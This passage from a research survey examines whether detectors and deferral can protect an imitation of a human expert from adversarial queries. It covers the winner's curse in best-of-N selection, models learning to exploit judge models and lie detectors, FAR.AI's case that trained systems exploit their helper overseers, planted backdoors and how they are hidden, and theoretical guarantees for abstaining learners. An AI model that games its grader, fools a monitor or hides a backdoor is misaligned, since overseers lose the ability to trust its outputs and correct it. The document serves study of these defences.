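| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The detector is still useful if the biologist reviews the winning plan before anyone acts on it. She would have to reject five overrated plans, instead of 100, to reach a sound one. This works only if she recognises the errors, and a wide enough search may also find plans that mislead her.

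The example assumes that a few errors are large enough to beat every sound plan. Small errors spread over all the plans do much less harm. They still produce a "winner's curse", in which the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the effect. Suppose the plans' true merits follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the copy's errors follow another with standard deviation e. On average, the copy overrates the winner of K plans by

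κ × e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is the average highest value among K draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.03 for four plans and about 4.86 for a million. An error that raises every rating equally is left out because it doesn't change which plan wins.

If s is 10 points and e is 5, the copy overrates the highest-rated of four plans by about 2 points and the highest-rated of a million by about 11. The plan chosen from the million is still very good, with a true merit about 43 points above average. Ordinary noise therefore makes the institute too optimistic, but the search is still useful. The more serious failure requires rare, very large errors.

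Models that judge other models' answers do make such errors. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested a judge that was about 98% accurate on ordinary answers to mathematics problems. Two answers that contained no mathematics each passed on more than 60% of problems. An accuracy test on ordinary answers would not have revealed this.

Hu and Tang also measured the winner's curse in practice, by having language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a small test. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on questions not used for selection. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. A larger test helps because much of the error comes from which questions happen to be in it. The institute can't get the same benefit by asking the copy to rate a plan again, because a copy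 that misunderstands the plan will probably misunderstand it every time.

The institute also should not use the copy's rating to estimate how good the winner is. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) warn against evaluating a chosen policy with the kind of model used to choose it. In a sample of 55 papers from one management journal, 53 used this method. An independent check by the biologist would avoid the bias, but a second copy trained on the same archive might share the first one's mistakes.

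### How wide a search is too wide?

A wider search is more likely to find an excellent plan and also more likely to find a badly overrated one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off for a system that generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest rating. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, they prove that the result falls short of a good alternative by at most

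C/N + √(N × ε²).

C is larger when the generator rarely produces good candidates, and ε² is the average squared error of the ratings. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second grows without limit. In some constructed cases, the loss does grow this fast.

Suppose the copy overrates 100 plans in a million by 50 points each and rates all the others perfectly. The average squared error is 0.0001 × 50² = 0.25, so the typical error is only half a point. But with 10,000 candidates, the second term is √(10,000 × 0.25) = 50 points, and the search has a 63% chance of including at least one overrated plan.

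A detector that catches 95% of the overrated plans reduces the average squared error to 0.0125. The second term then reaches 50 points at 200,000 candidates instead of 10,000. The search can therefore be 20 times as wide and equally safe, but a search through a million plans is still too wide.

Huang, Block and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, which picks a candidate at random but gives those with high ratings a better chance, up to a limit. Suppose the limit is 100 times a plan's original chance of one in a million. The five overrated plans that the detector missed then have at most a 0.05% chance between them of being chosen. The drawback is that the institute usually gets a very good plan instead of the best one.

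The cautious rule's guarantee provably does not weaken as the number of candidates grows. On a set of school mathematics problems, keeping the top-rated answer improved accuracy at first and then reduced it, while accuracy under the cautious rule did not decline in this way. However, the guarantee is relative to how often the generator produces each candidate, so it gives little protection if the planner has learned to write overrated plans or if an attacker supplies most of them.

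Some alignment researchers would avoid such searches altogether. One argues that any system built to find plans that a grader rates highly has an incentive to find inputs that fool the grader, and doubts that anyone will build a grader that can withstand this. Another compares the problem to a person's own planning, where considering more options brings better ideas but also more chances to be badly misled. A planner that simply keeps the top-rated plan has no check against this, but a person can limit the search or improve their judgement before searching further. They may even realise that, because their judgement is flawed, "consider everything and do whatever seems best" is a bad plan.

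### When attempts are not independent

The formula 1 − (1 − m)^N assumes that each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability, so it can overstate the chance that a detector misses something. Suppose 100 bad plans are rewordings of a single plan, and the detector catches either all of them or none. With a miss rate of 1%, the formula gives a 63% chance that at least one gets through, but the actual chance is 1%, in which case all 100 get through.

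The formula can also make a detector look much better than it is, because a search can use failed attempts to guide later ones. Suppose a bad query passes only if three features of its wording are right, and a random wording has a 1 in 100 chance of getting each feature right. Random search would need about a million attempts on average. A search with feedback on each feature could find them one at a time, in about 300 attempts.

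Random search is a reasonable model of a planner that writes all its plans before the copy rates any of them. It is a poor model of reinforcement learning, a copy that rewords a question after each answer, or an attacker who studies the detector's responses.

The miss rate also depends on which bad queries the search tends to produce. Suppose the planner writes one kind of bad plan once in 1,000 attempts and another once in a million, and the detector misses 2% of the first kind and 50% of the second. Among a million plans, the detector would miss about 20 of the first kind and an average of 0.5 of the second. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, the miss rate would be 26%, and the second kind would seem the greater danger.

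Lyu and colleagues tested this idea by training a small language model to solve mathematics problems, with a judge model as its only source of reward. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer. For each kind, they multiplied how often the model produced it at the start by how often the judge accepted it. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first kind of answer it exploited had the highest product in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

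The same experiment suggests that a search may not find errors that its starting point almost never produces. The original model gave worthless answers of these kinds only 19 times in about 175,000 attempts, so the researchers had to add examples to its training data to get it to exploit the judges. Three comparison runs without those examples showed no exploitation in 300 training steps. A longer search or a larger model might still have found an exploit.

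The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. It rarely earned a reward by solving them, so each worthless answer the judge accepted had a larger effect on training. If the same applies to planning, the institute should be most suspicious of a high rating when sound plans are hard to find, which is probably also when it most wants help from a search.

### Making bad inputs harder to find

In 2016, Christiano proposed measuring a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly. Reliability, by contrast, concerns occasional failures that happen by chance. Asking several copies of the biologist can help if each gives a reckless answer one time in a thousand, but a clever argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others too.

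What Christiano calls security amplification is meant to make a system much harder to attack, and then repeat the process. Each round has to multiply the difficulty. Suppose finding a bad input takes 1,000 attempts at first. After five rounds, it will take 100 million attempts if each round makes it ten times harder, but only 6,000 if each round adds another 1,000. Adding detectors doesn't necessarily multiply the difficulty each round, because a second detector with the same blind spots as the first adds almost nothing.

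Christiano originally suggested a method he called meta-execution, in which many copies process an input in small pieces so that no copy reads all of it. An attacker would then have to make the group itself assemble the harmful idea. Christiano later added a note that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own. He had also said from the start that the process must start with a fairly secure system, because there is little hope of improving one that often fails on random inputs.

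Even if security amplification worked, it would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human. Training a model to reproduce the improved judgement can introduce new ones. Christiano agreed, when asked, that an image classifier trained by this method would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Existing classifiers are already distilled from human judgements, and they are vulnerable. The biologist's copy could therefore be fooled by a plan that would not fool her.

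In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano guesses how secure a careful, well-briefed person is to begin with. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random queries contained nothing that would turn such a person against the people they were helping. He would feel unsafe with 10³⁰ queries, and doesn't know where the danger begins between those two numbers. He suspects that even slight selection would make harmful queries 10 to 1,000 times as common as they are under random sampling.

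These guesses leave little safety margin for a large amplified system. The full tree described earlier contains about 1.1 billion people, so a single question from a user produces more than ten times as many queries as the number Christiano was comfortable with. If the tree's subquestions are also slightly optimised, the margin shrinks further. The guesses are also about a real person, and training may give a copy extra weaknesses.

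### Can a helper withstand the system it checks?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, extends the concern to most plans for making AI safe. Many of these plans use one or more "helper" models to train or check a main system. The paper argues that an attacker with moderate resources can exploit any current machine-learning system that does anything non-trivial. Helpers are machine-learning systems too, so the main system may learn to exploit them. This can happen even if the main system is neither clever nor hostile, because ordinary training can lead it to exploit a helper's mistakes if doing so earns a reward.

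FAR.AI subjectively rated each approach on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a learned model of human preferences | Medium | High | High |
| Using AI to help people supervise AI, for example through debate | Medium | High | High |
| Plain imitation | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
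| Imitative amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools for testing or inspecting a finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In imitative amplification, the helper is the original imitator and the main system is its amplified version. Copies of the imitator have little incentive to ask subquestions that would make them fail, because they are trying to answer the question. But they are well able to find such subquestions, because they may know a lot about their own weaknesses. FAR.AI adds that a single harmful subquestion could "infect" the rest of the tree as its answer spreads.

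These ratings apply to a tree of careful copies working together. If the institute instead trains a planner to get high ratings from the biologist's copy, the copy is in the same position as the learned model of human preferences in the first row, and the incentive becomes high. The detector is also a helper. Using it only to check a finished system reduces the incentive, but developers may not want to abandon an expensive system after one failed check. Each time they adjust the training and check again, the system gets another chance to pass. With a miss rate of 5%, ten independent attempts would give an unsafe system about a 40% chance of passing.

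FAR.AI researchers trained an attacker against the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays far better than any human. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and the search improves on the network's judgement much as a tree of copies is meant to improve on one copy. An early attack failed once KataGo searched 32 positions, but a later one still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million.

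The Go results suggest that amplification can remove a shallow weakness but leave a deeper one. They also show that a system can ordinarily perform excellently and still have serious weaknesses. But the attacker was trained specifically to beat KataGo, so this case is closer to the company with the microscope than to copies trying to help one another.

FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance of solving the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of solving it only afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. By "solving" it meant only that nobody could practically exploit an AI system to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI therefore favoured methods that would keep working even if some of the models were vulnerable, and called for measurements of how robustness changes as models grow.

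*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) later supplied some of those measurements. It found that larger models are not reliably harder to attack unless developers also train them to resist attacks. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, attacks succeeded more often. But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computing power than defending it. This gives some reason for optimism about future imitators, but little about present ones.

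In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that read a language model's activations and sent suspected lies to a careful reviewer. A careless reviewer, who usually preferred a convincing lie to the truth, judged everything else. The researchers simulated both reviewers and trained models on the resulting preferences. Even when the detector caught 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of the answers from the smallest trained model (1 billion parameters) and 14% of those from the largest (405 billion).

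Undetected lies thus made up more than 1% of the final answers, even though the detector missed only 1% of lies in the training data. Exploitation of the detector doesn't explain all of them, because the models were already giving some deceptive answers before reinforcement learning began. With detectors that caught at least 90% of lies, reinforcement learning reduced undetected deception in the larger models. The improvement with size is encouraging, since larger models might have become better at exploiting the detector.

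The test was relatively mild because the detector only helped label the training data and its score was never part of the reward. Detectors that use activations have also failed on inputs optimised against them.

The detector also raised many more false alarms when Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on different questions from those used to train the model, though it still caught most lies. In one family of models, a detector set to catch 90% of lies flagged more than 30% of honest answers. At that rate, the biologist would have to answer almost a third of the institute's harmless queries herself.

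## What can be guaranteed when an adversary chooses the queries?

A theorem can cover every attack of a given kind, including ones nobody has thought of, while experiments only show how a detector did against the attacks someone tried. Learning theorists have proved such guarantees for systems that may decline to answer, which an imitator would do by deferring. Each guarantee relies on assumptions about the attacker, the correct answers or both, and a copy of a person violates at least one of those assumptions.

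Most of the results use the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of yes-or-no rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. For example, the rules "approve any dose above a", with a different limit a for each rule, can approve or reject any single dose. But no rule approves a low dose and rejects a higher one, so their VC dimension is 1. A learner generally needs more examples when the dimension is higher.

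### Can a detector learn from ordinary queries alone?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study a detector that trains on n ordinary inputs and no foreign ones, then faces a mixture in which an unknown share α is foreign. They call detection learnable for a collection of situations if, as n grows, one training method approaches the lowest error that the detector's rules allow, at a rate that holds for every situation in the collection.

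If the collection contains every possible pair of ordinary and foreign distributions, detection is not learnable for any detector that has a real choice of rules, because some of those pairs overlap. Suppose half of ordinary queries are A and half are B, while half of foreign queries are B and half are C. The detector should accept A and flag C. If 10% of queries are foreign, accepting B gives an overall error rate of 5% and flagging it gives 45%. If 90% are foreign, the two rates swap. The archive looks the same in both cases, so the detector can't learn whether to accept or flag B, even from an infinite archive.

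Even without the overlap, detection remains unlearnable if the detector's rules have a finite VC dimension, there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept, and every input has at least one rule that flags it. Neural networks commonly meet these conditions. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the results to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They also proved that, without overlap, detection with a standard type of network is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

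With a finite vocabulary, there are only finitely many queries of limited length. A detector could therefore in principle flag every query it has not seen before, and its false alarms would stop once its archive contained every ordinary query. The theorem allows this kind of success but does not make it practical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10²³⁵ sequences of 50 tokens.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. When only finitely many ordinary distributions are possible, the condition is that each has a single rule that is nearly the best both for ordinary inputs and for every foreign distribution that might accompany them. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

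Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, where they also consider a weaker guarantee that lets the amount of training data needed differ from one situation to another. Even this guarantee is impossible if all one knows is that ordinary and foreign inputs don't overlap, a result that disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The guarantee is possible if every foreign input lies more than a known distance τ from every ordinary one. The detector then accepts inputs within τ of an archive query and flags the rest. It never accepts a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as the archive grows.

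This rule would stop an attacker who had read the whole archive if every foreign query were more than τ from the archive. But an attacker can choose a query within τ of the archive, like the earlier one about the worse structure, and that query can still get an unfaithful answer.

### Is spotting a tampered query easier than answering it?

Many attacks make small changes to an ordinary input. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that recognising such changes and answering correctly in spite of them are almost equivalent tasks if computing time doesn't matter, even though recognising them looks easier.

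Tramèr's detector either answers an input or rejects it. It is robust on an input up to distance ε if it answers that input correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the same answer or rejects. Suppose it fails to answer correctly on a share α of ordinary inputs and fails to be robust on a share β. Then one can build a classifier that never rejects, errs on at most a share α of ordinary inputs, and fails to be robust up to distance ε/2 on at most a share β.

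The classifier handles a possibly altered input x̂ as follows.

1. It runs the detector on x̂ and repeats the detector's answer if there is one.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and gives the detector's answer to that input.
3. If it finds none, it guesses.

Suppose inputs are points on a line, x is at 0 and ε is 2. An attacker changes the input from x to 0.9, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from −0.1 to 1.9 for a point the detector accepts. The search will find one, because the detector accepts x and x is in this range. Every point in the range is also within 2 of x, where the detector gives no wrong answers, so the answer at the point it finds is right. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

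The search is far too slow for a large neural network, so the classifier is impractical, but Tramèr uses it to test whether published claims are plausible. The construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power. For example, a hypothetical detector that is 90% robust on CIFAR-10 at a certain size of alteration would imply a classifier that is 90% robust at half that size, where the best known classifier reached about 79%. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed robustness implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Researchers have since broken many of these detectors completely.

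Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust up to ε if it rejects any input that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2.

For the biologist's copy, the theorem applies to rewordings that leave her answer unchanged. If a company promises a detector that stops every harmful rewording of up to ten words, it is also promising that, given unlimited computing time, it could produce a copy that no rewording of up to five words can fool. The institute should doubt both claims equally. But the theorem holds only where x and everything near it have the same right answer, so it does not apply where changing one word would reverse her answer. It also does not cover attackers who write new queries from scratch.

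### When can a defender recognise a planted trigger?

An attacker with access to the copy's training could plant a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at ARC, 2024) studies how to detect a backdoor when it is used, and defines success in terms of a game.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no function f from a known set.
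2. Chance draws a trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f\* from the same set. It must differ from f on the trigger, and on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description and see its values on random inputs.

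If d is the VC dimension of the set, the best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε) ),

where Θ stands for "in proportion to, up to constant factors". The defender can be nearly certain only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The attacker's best strategy shows why. The attacker picks d inputs that the functions can label in every combination, makes them equally likely, and chooses an f that labels them at random. Changing only the trigger's label then affects 1/d of the inputs and leaves another random labelling, so nothing about it looks wrong.

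The defender predicts what the function's value should be on an input and compares that with the actual value. Suppose d is 10 and ε is one in a million. From the function's values on 99,999 random inputs, a classical method predicts its value on a new one with an average error of at most 10/100,000, or 0.01%. There is at most a 10% chance that the sample includes an input on which f\* differs from f, which could make the prediction wrong. The defender therefore repeats the prediction with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's actual value, the defender reports a trigger.

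That defence amounts to learning the function again, which can take an infeasible amount of computation. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore also consider defenders limited to polynomial time, where running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An efficient defence exists for any set of functions that such a defender could learn efficiently, and also for some sets that no efficient method can learn.

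However, no efficient defence exists for the set of all polynomial-size circuits if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. In the proof, the attacker hides the trigger by scrambling programs so that no efficient method can tell apart two that compute the same function. A defender with unlimited computing power would still win for small enough ε, because the VC dimension of these circuits is only polynomial.

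Decision trees are an encouraging exception. When all inputs are equally likely, a defender can check an input in the time it takes to run a single tree, which is faster than learning the tree. The defence examines how the tree reaches its answer, so it resembles the explanation-based detection that ARC hoped to apply to neural networks.

All of this depends on the trigger being random. Suppose each function accepts exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that accepts only the trigger and an f\* that accepts only some other random input. In both cases, the defender would see a function that accepts one random input, along with an unrelated input, and could do no better than guess at random.

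A search for queries that fool the copy of the biologist breaks this assumption because it selects queries for the errors they cause. The game also compares the altered copy with a clean copy rather than with the biologist, so an error that the clean copy already makes does not count as a backdoor. Even for real backdoors, the VC dimension of a network with billions of weights is probably enormous, so the statistical guarantee would apply only if the attacker changed very few answers.

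### A learner that must be right or defer

Other theorists ask how often the copy must defer to stay safe. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) set a strict standard, called KWIK, in *Knows What It Knows*. An adversary picks a target function from a known set and then picks the inputs one by one. The learner must answer each to within ε or say "I don't know". It observes the right answer, possibly with noise, only after saying "I don't know". A single inaccurate answer fails the whole run, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must stay below a fixed limit.

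The simplest method keeps a list of every function that fits the evidence so far. If they all agree on a query, it gives their answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", gets the correct answer, and removes the functions that were wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one function, so a method that starts with N functions outputs it at most N − 1 times.

Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar with one troublemaker and one peacemaker. A fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is there without the peacemaker. With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cat, there are six possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. Suppose Bob is the troublemaker and Cat is the peacemaker, written "Bob–Cat" in the table.

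| Who is in the bar | Pairs that predict a fight | Pairs that predict no fight | Learner's answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | None | All six | No fight | No fight |
| Ann | Ann–Bob, Ann–Cat | The other four | I don't know | No fight, so two pairs go |
| Ann and Bob | Bob–Cat | Bob–Ann, Cat–Ann, Cat–Bob | I don't know | A fight, so three pairs go |
| Bob and Cat | None | Bob–Cat | No fight | No fight |

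The learner answered "I don't know" twice, out of a possible five times. It answered the first case correctly without having seen any examples, because every pair predicted the same thing. The learner therefore doesn't defer just because a case is unfamiliar.

The standard requires a very large number of deferrals for some simple sets of functions. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider functions that return yes for exactly one input. Suppose the biologist would say "stop" to one query out of 1,048,576 and "go ahead" to all the others. An adversary can leave the "stop" query until last, so a learner that is not allowed to make mistakes has to defer 1,048,575 times.

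Allowing a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of deferrals. With N functions and k permitted mistakes, Sayedi and colleagues' algorithm defers at most (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) times. For a million functions, this is at most 2,000 deferrals with one mistake and 300 with two, compared with 999,999 with none. When one mistake is allowed, the learner goes with the majority if fewer than 1,000 functions disagree with it, and otherwise defers. Each deferral before the mistake therefore removes at least 1,000 functions, and the mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 on the list.

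These bounds count mistakes but ignore how serious each one is. In the "stop" example, a learner allowed one mistake never has to defer. It can answer "go ahead" until it is wrong, which happens only on the one query where the biologist would have said "stop".

People's inconsistency causes a further difficulty. If the biologist says yes to a query with some fixed probability, estimating it to within ε takes

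(1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

independent answers. That is 738 answers to a single query for an error of five percentage points and 95% confidence. For linear functions of d variables, noise raises the limit on deferrals from d to roughly d³/ε⁴.

MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* acknowledges that KWIK works only for very simple sets of functions and assumes realizability, meaning that the true function is on the list. KWIK's limit on deferrals is meant to hold even when the true function is missing, but the answers may then be wrong. A copy of the biologist could therefore stop deferring within the limit and confidently give answers that she would never give. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator allows for random answers and infinite lists, but it also needs the true model on its list.

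As a remedy, MIRI proposed requiring only that the learner's starting beliefs give each possible function at least 1/k of the probability it should have. Early results suggested that this could avoid catastrophic behaviour in some settings, but the work was unfinished.

### Seeing the whole batch before answering

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows an attacker to choose any test inputs. Some inputs may be so far from the training data that nothing determines their answers, and an attacker who finds a single error can repeat it until almost every answer is wrong. The learner must therefore be able to abstain, and it must see the whole batch of test inputs, without their correct answers, before deciding which to answer.

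Suppose the biologist approves doses within one unknown range, and the archive contains only doses that she rejected. The approved range contains no archive dose, so it lies inside a single gap between neighbouring archive doses. The learner abstains in every gap that contains more than five of the new doses and answers "reject" everywhere else. It makes at most five errors, however the attacker chooses the doses. If the attacker sends the same misjudged dose 1,000 times, its gap contains more than five new doses, so the learner abstains there.

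The general method, Rejectron, trains a rule h on the archive. It then looks for another rule of the same type that agrees with h on nearly all of the archive but often disagrees with it on the new batch. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such rule remains. This deliberate search can find disagreements that an ensemble of copies would reveal only by chance.

For n training inputs, n test inputs and rules of VC dimension d, the error rate on the test inputs plus the abstention rate on ordinary inputs is at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can do much better. With d = 10 and n = 20,000, √(d/n) is about 2%, while d/n, the usual error bound when test inputs resemble the training data, is 0.05%. There is no fixed limit on abstentions for the test batch itself, and the learner may have to abstain on all of it if it has nothing in common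 with the training data.

In a small experiment on handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues filled the test set with repeated copies of letters that the classifier got wrong. In another test, they added capitals to the test set of a classifier trained only on lower-case letters. A simple version of their method was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of the letters it rejected were adversarial copies or capitals.

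A planner that writes a million plans before the copy rates any of them could supply such a batch. But a 2% error rate still allows 20,000 wrong ratings, and the planner would use only the highest-rated plan, whose rating may be wrong. The method suits a tree of copies less well, because many subquestions depend on earlier answers, so the complete batch doesn't exist in advance.

The guarantee also assumes that the right answers follow one fixed rule of the expected type. If even the best available rule is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η. For η = 1%, that is around 10%. An expert who sometimes changes her mind could easily push η above 1%.

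### Injected queries in a live stream

Most institutes would have to answer queries as they arrive. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. Ordinary queries come from a fixed distribution, but an attacker can replace any of them with a query of their choice. The learner isn't told which ones the attacker chose. Its score counts every wrong answer and every abstention on an ordinary query, but not abstentions on the attacker's queries.

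Without abstention, an attacker can force even a very simple learner to make unlimited mistakes. Suppose the biologist approves every dose above an exact limit. The attacker can keep asking about doses in the range that is still undecided, and in the worst case the learner is wrong every time. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an attacker can force on the best possible learner. It is infinite for dose limits, although their VC dimension is only 1.

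A learner that knows the distribution of ordinary queries can limit both its mistakes and its wasted abstentions. Any dose in the undecided range splits it into two parts, and the right answer determines which part stays undecided. The learner gives the answer that would leave the part where ordinary queries are more common. If that answer is wrong, the other part remains, so each mistake at least halves the probability that an ordinary query falls in the undecided range. After 20 mistakes, this probability is below one in a million. The learner then abstains throughout the range, which wastes less than one abstention on average in a million ordinary queries. The attacker can inject any number of queries without adding to these wasted abstentions.

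For more complicated rules, Goel and colleagues measure uncertainty by the probability that every combination of answers to several random ordinary queries is still possible. The learner abstains when it is very uncertain and the answer would teach it little. Over T queries, its total error is on the order of d² × log T, where d is the VC dimension of the rules. For a learner that doesn't know the distribution of ordinary queries, they obtained a total error on the order of √(T log T) for rules of VC dimension 1. Ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 3,700 for a million queries, compared with about 20 in the example.

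*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) continues the work on unknown distributions. Its algorithm estimates the remaining uncertainty, and one of its rules is to abstain when neither answer would reduce the estimate by more than 10%. The proof relies on the estimate staying within 20% of the true value.

This approach needs feedback that an imitator doesn't get. Goel and colleagues' learner receives the right answer after every query. When the distribution is known, it can do without the answers to queries on which it abstained, but it must still be told about its mistakes. The biologist's copy sees her answer only when it defers. If it answers wrongly, it gets no correction, and the undecided range doesn't shrink.

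### Asking for help before a catastrophe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that either acts or asks a mentor at each step. The agent learns only from the mentor's replies, which is exactly the feedback that deferral provides. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. The goal is to make the agent's chance almost as good as the mentor's while asking on a share of steps that shrinks as T grows.

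Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which lets the agent apply what it learns in one situation to another. If the agent is in situation x but takes the mentor's action for x′, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Even with this assumption, any agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case if the share of situations in which it asks the mentor falls to zero.

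Suppose situations are random points between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has its own correct action, which can't be inferred from the other sections. With L = 1, a wrong action causes catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 times learns the correct action in at most 1,000 sections. It guesses in the rest and makes about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor's is 100%.

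The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary chooses only the distribution from which each situation is drawn and cannot concentrate it too heavily on a few situations. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the reply. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the proposed action.

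That second check is a distance-based detector with a useful refinement. If the biologist's copy is about to approve a shortcut, a nearby query counts as a precedent only if she approved a shortcut in response to it.

When situations have n dimensions, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The table shows both expressions for T = 1,000,000 steps.

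| Dimensions | Extra risk over all steps | Share of steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 97% |

The guarantee is therefore strong for problems that take only a few numbers to describe, such as controlling a thermostat, but almost useless for those that take 100, and questions in ordinary language probably take more. The algorithm can use any distance under which local generalization holds, and the engineers don't need to know what the dimensions mean, but someone still has to supply a detector that measures such a distance.

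The theorem allows for an imperfect mentor, since it guarantees only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. It is unknown whether an agent can succeed with a finite VC dimension against an attacker who picks each situation exactly. Without local generalization or some substitute, the agent might have to avoid every mistake, which is impossible even under the milder attack.

### What the guarantees have in common

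The table compares the positive results. N is the number of functions on the learner's list, d is the VC dimension, n is the number of training inputs, and T is the number of queries. The rates omit constants, and some also omit logarithmic factors.

| Result | Who picks the queries | What it assumes about the right answers | What it promises | How often the system abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
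| Distance rule of Garov and Chaudhuri | Anyone, but foreign queries stay more than τ from ordinary ones | Nothing, since it only sorts queries | It accepts no foreign query | On all foreign queries and ever fewer ordinary ones |
| KWIK, by Li, Littman and Walsh | An adversary, one at a time | They follow one function on the list | No wrong answers | At most N − 1 times |
| KWIK with k mistakes, by Sayedi and colleagues | An adversary, one at a time | They follow one function on the list | At most k wrong answers | At most (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) times |
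| Rejectron, by Goldwasser and colleagues | An adversary, in a batch | They follow one fixed rule from a known class | Errors on about √(d/n) of the batch | On about √(d/n) of ordinary queries, with no fixed limit for others |
| Injected queries, by Goel and colleagues | Chance, with an adversary's additions | They follow one rule from a known class, and the learner finds out its mistakes | About d² log T errors, if it knows the ordinary distribution | The same limit covers ordinary queries, with no limit for injected ones |
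| Asking for help, by Plaut and colleagues | An adversary, with limits for some classes | They follow one policy from a known class, and similar situations have similarly safe actions | Nearly the mentor's own safety | On a share that falls to zero, very slowly in many dimensions |

Every result that limits wrong answers assumes that the demonstrator follows a fixed rule from a class the learner knows. The biologist probably does not meet this assumption, because her answers vary and no one can write down a manageable class that is sure to contain her.

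An institute could come closer by narrowing what the copy may answer. Suppose colleagues had to submit each query as a form with five yes-or-no items, giving 32 possible forms, and the copy could reply only "repeat the experiment" or "don't". If the biologist always gave the same reply to the same form, the copy could defer to her once on each form and then repeat her replies without error, no matter who filled in the forms or why. If her replies varied, estimating her probabilities to within five percentage points would take 738 replies per form, or about 23,600 in total, which is more than her ten-year archive contains. Attackers would then target the earlier step of deciding which boxes to tick, which none of these theorems covers.

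## What should happen to a flagged query, and what does it cost?

A flag means only that a query's score passed the threshold, so the institute still has to choose a response. It can refuse to answer, show the copy's answer with a warning, defer to the biologist, split the query into more ordinary ones, or add the biologist's answer to the training data. The downside of each response depends largely on how many flags are false alarms.

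### How many flags are right?

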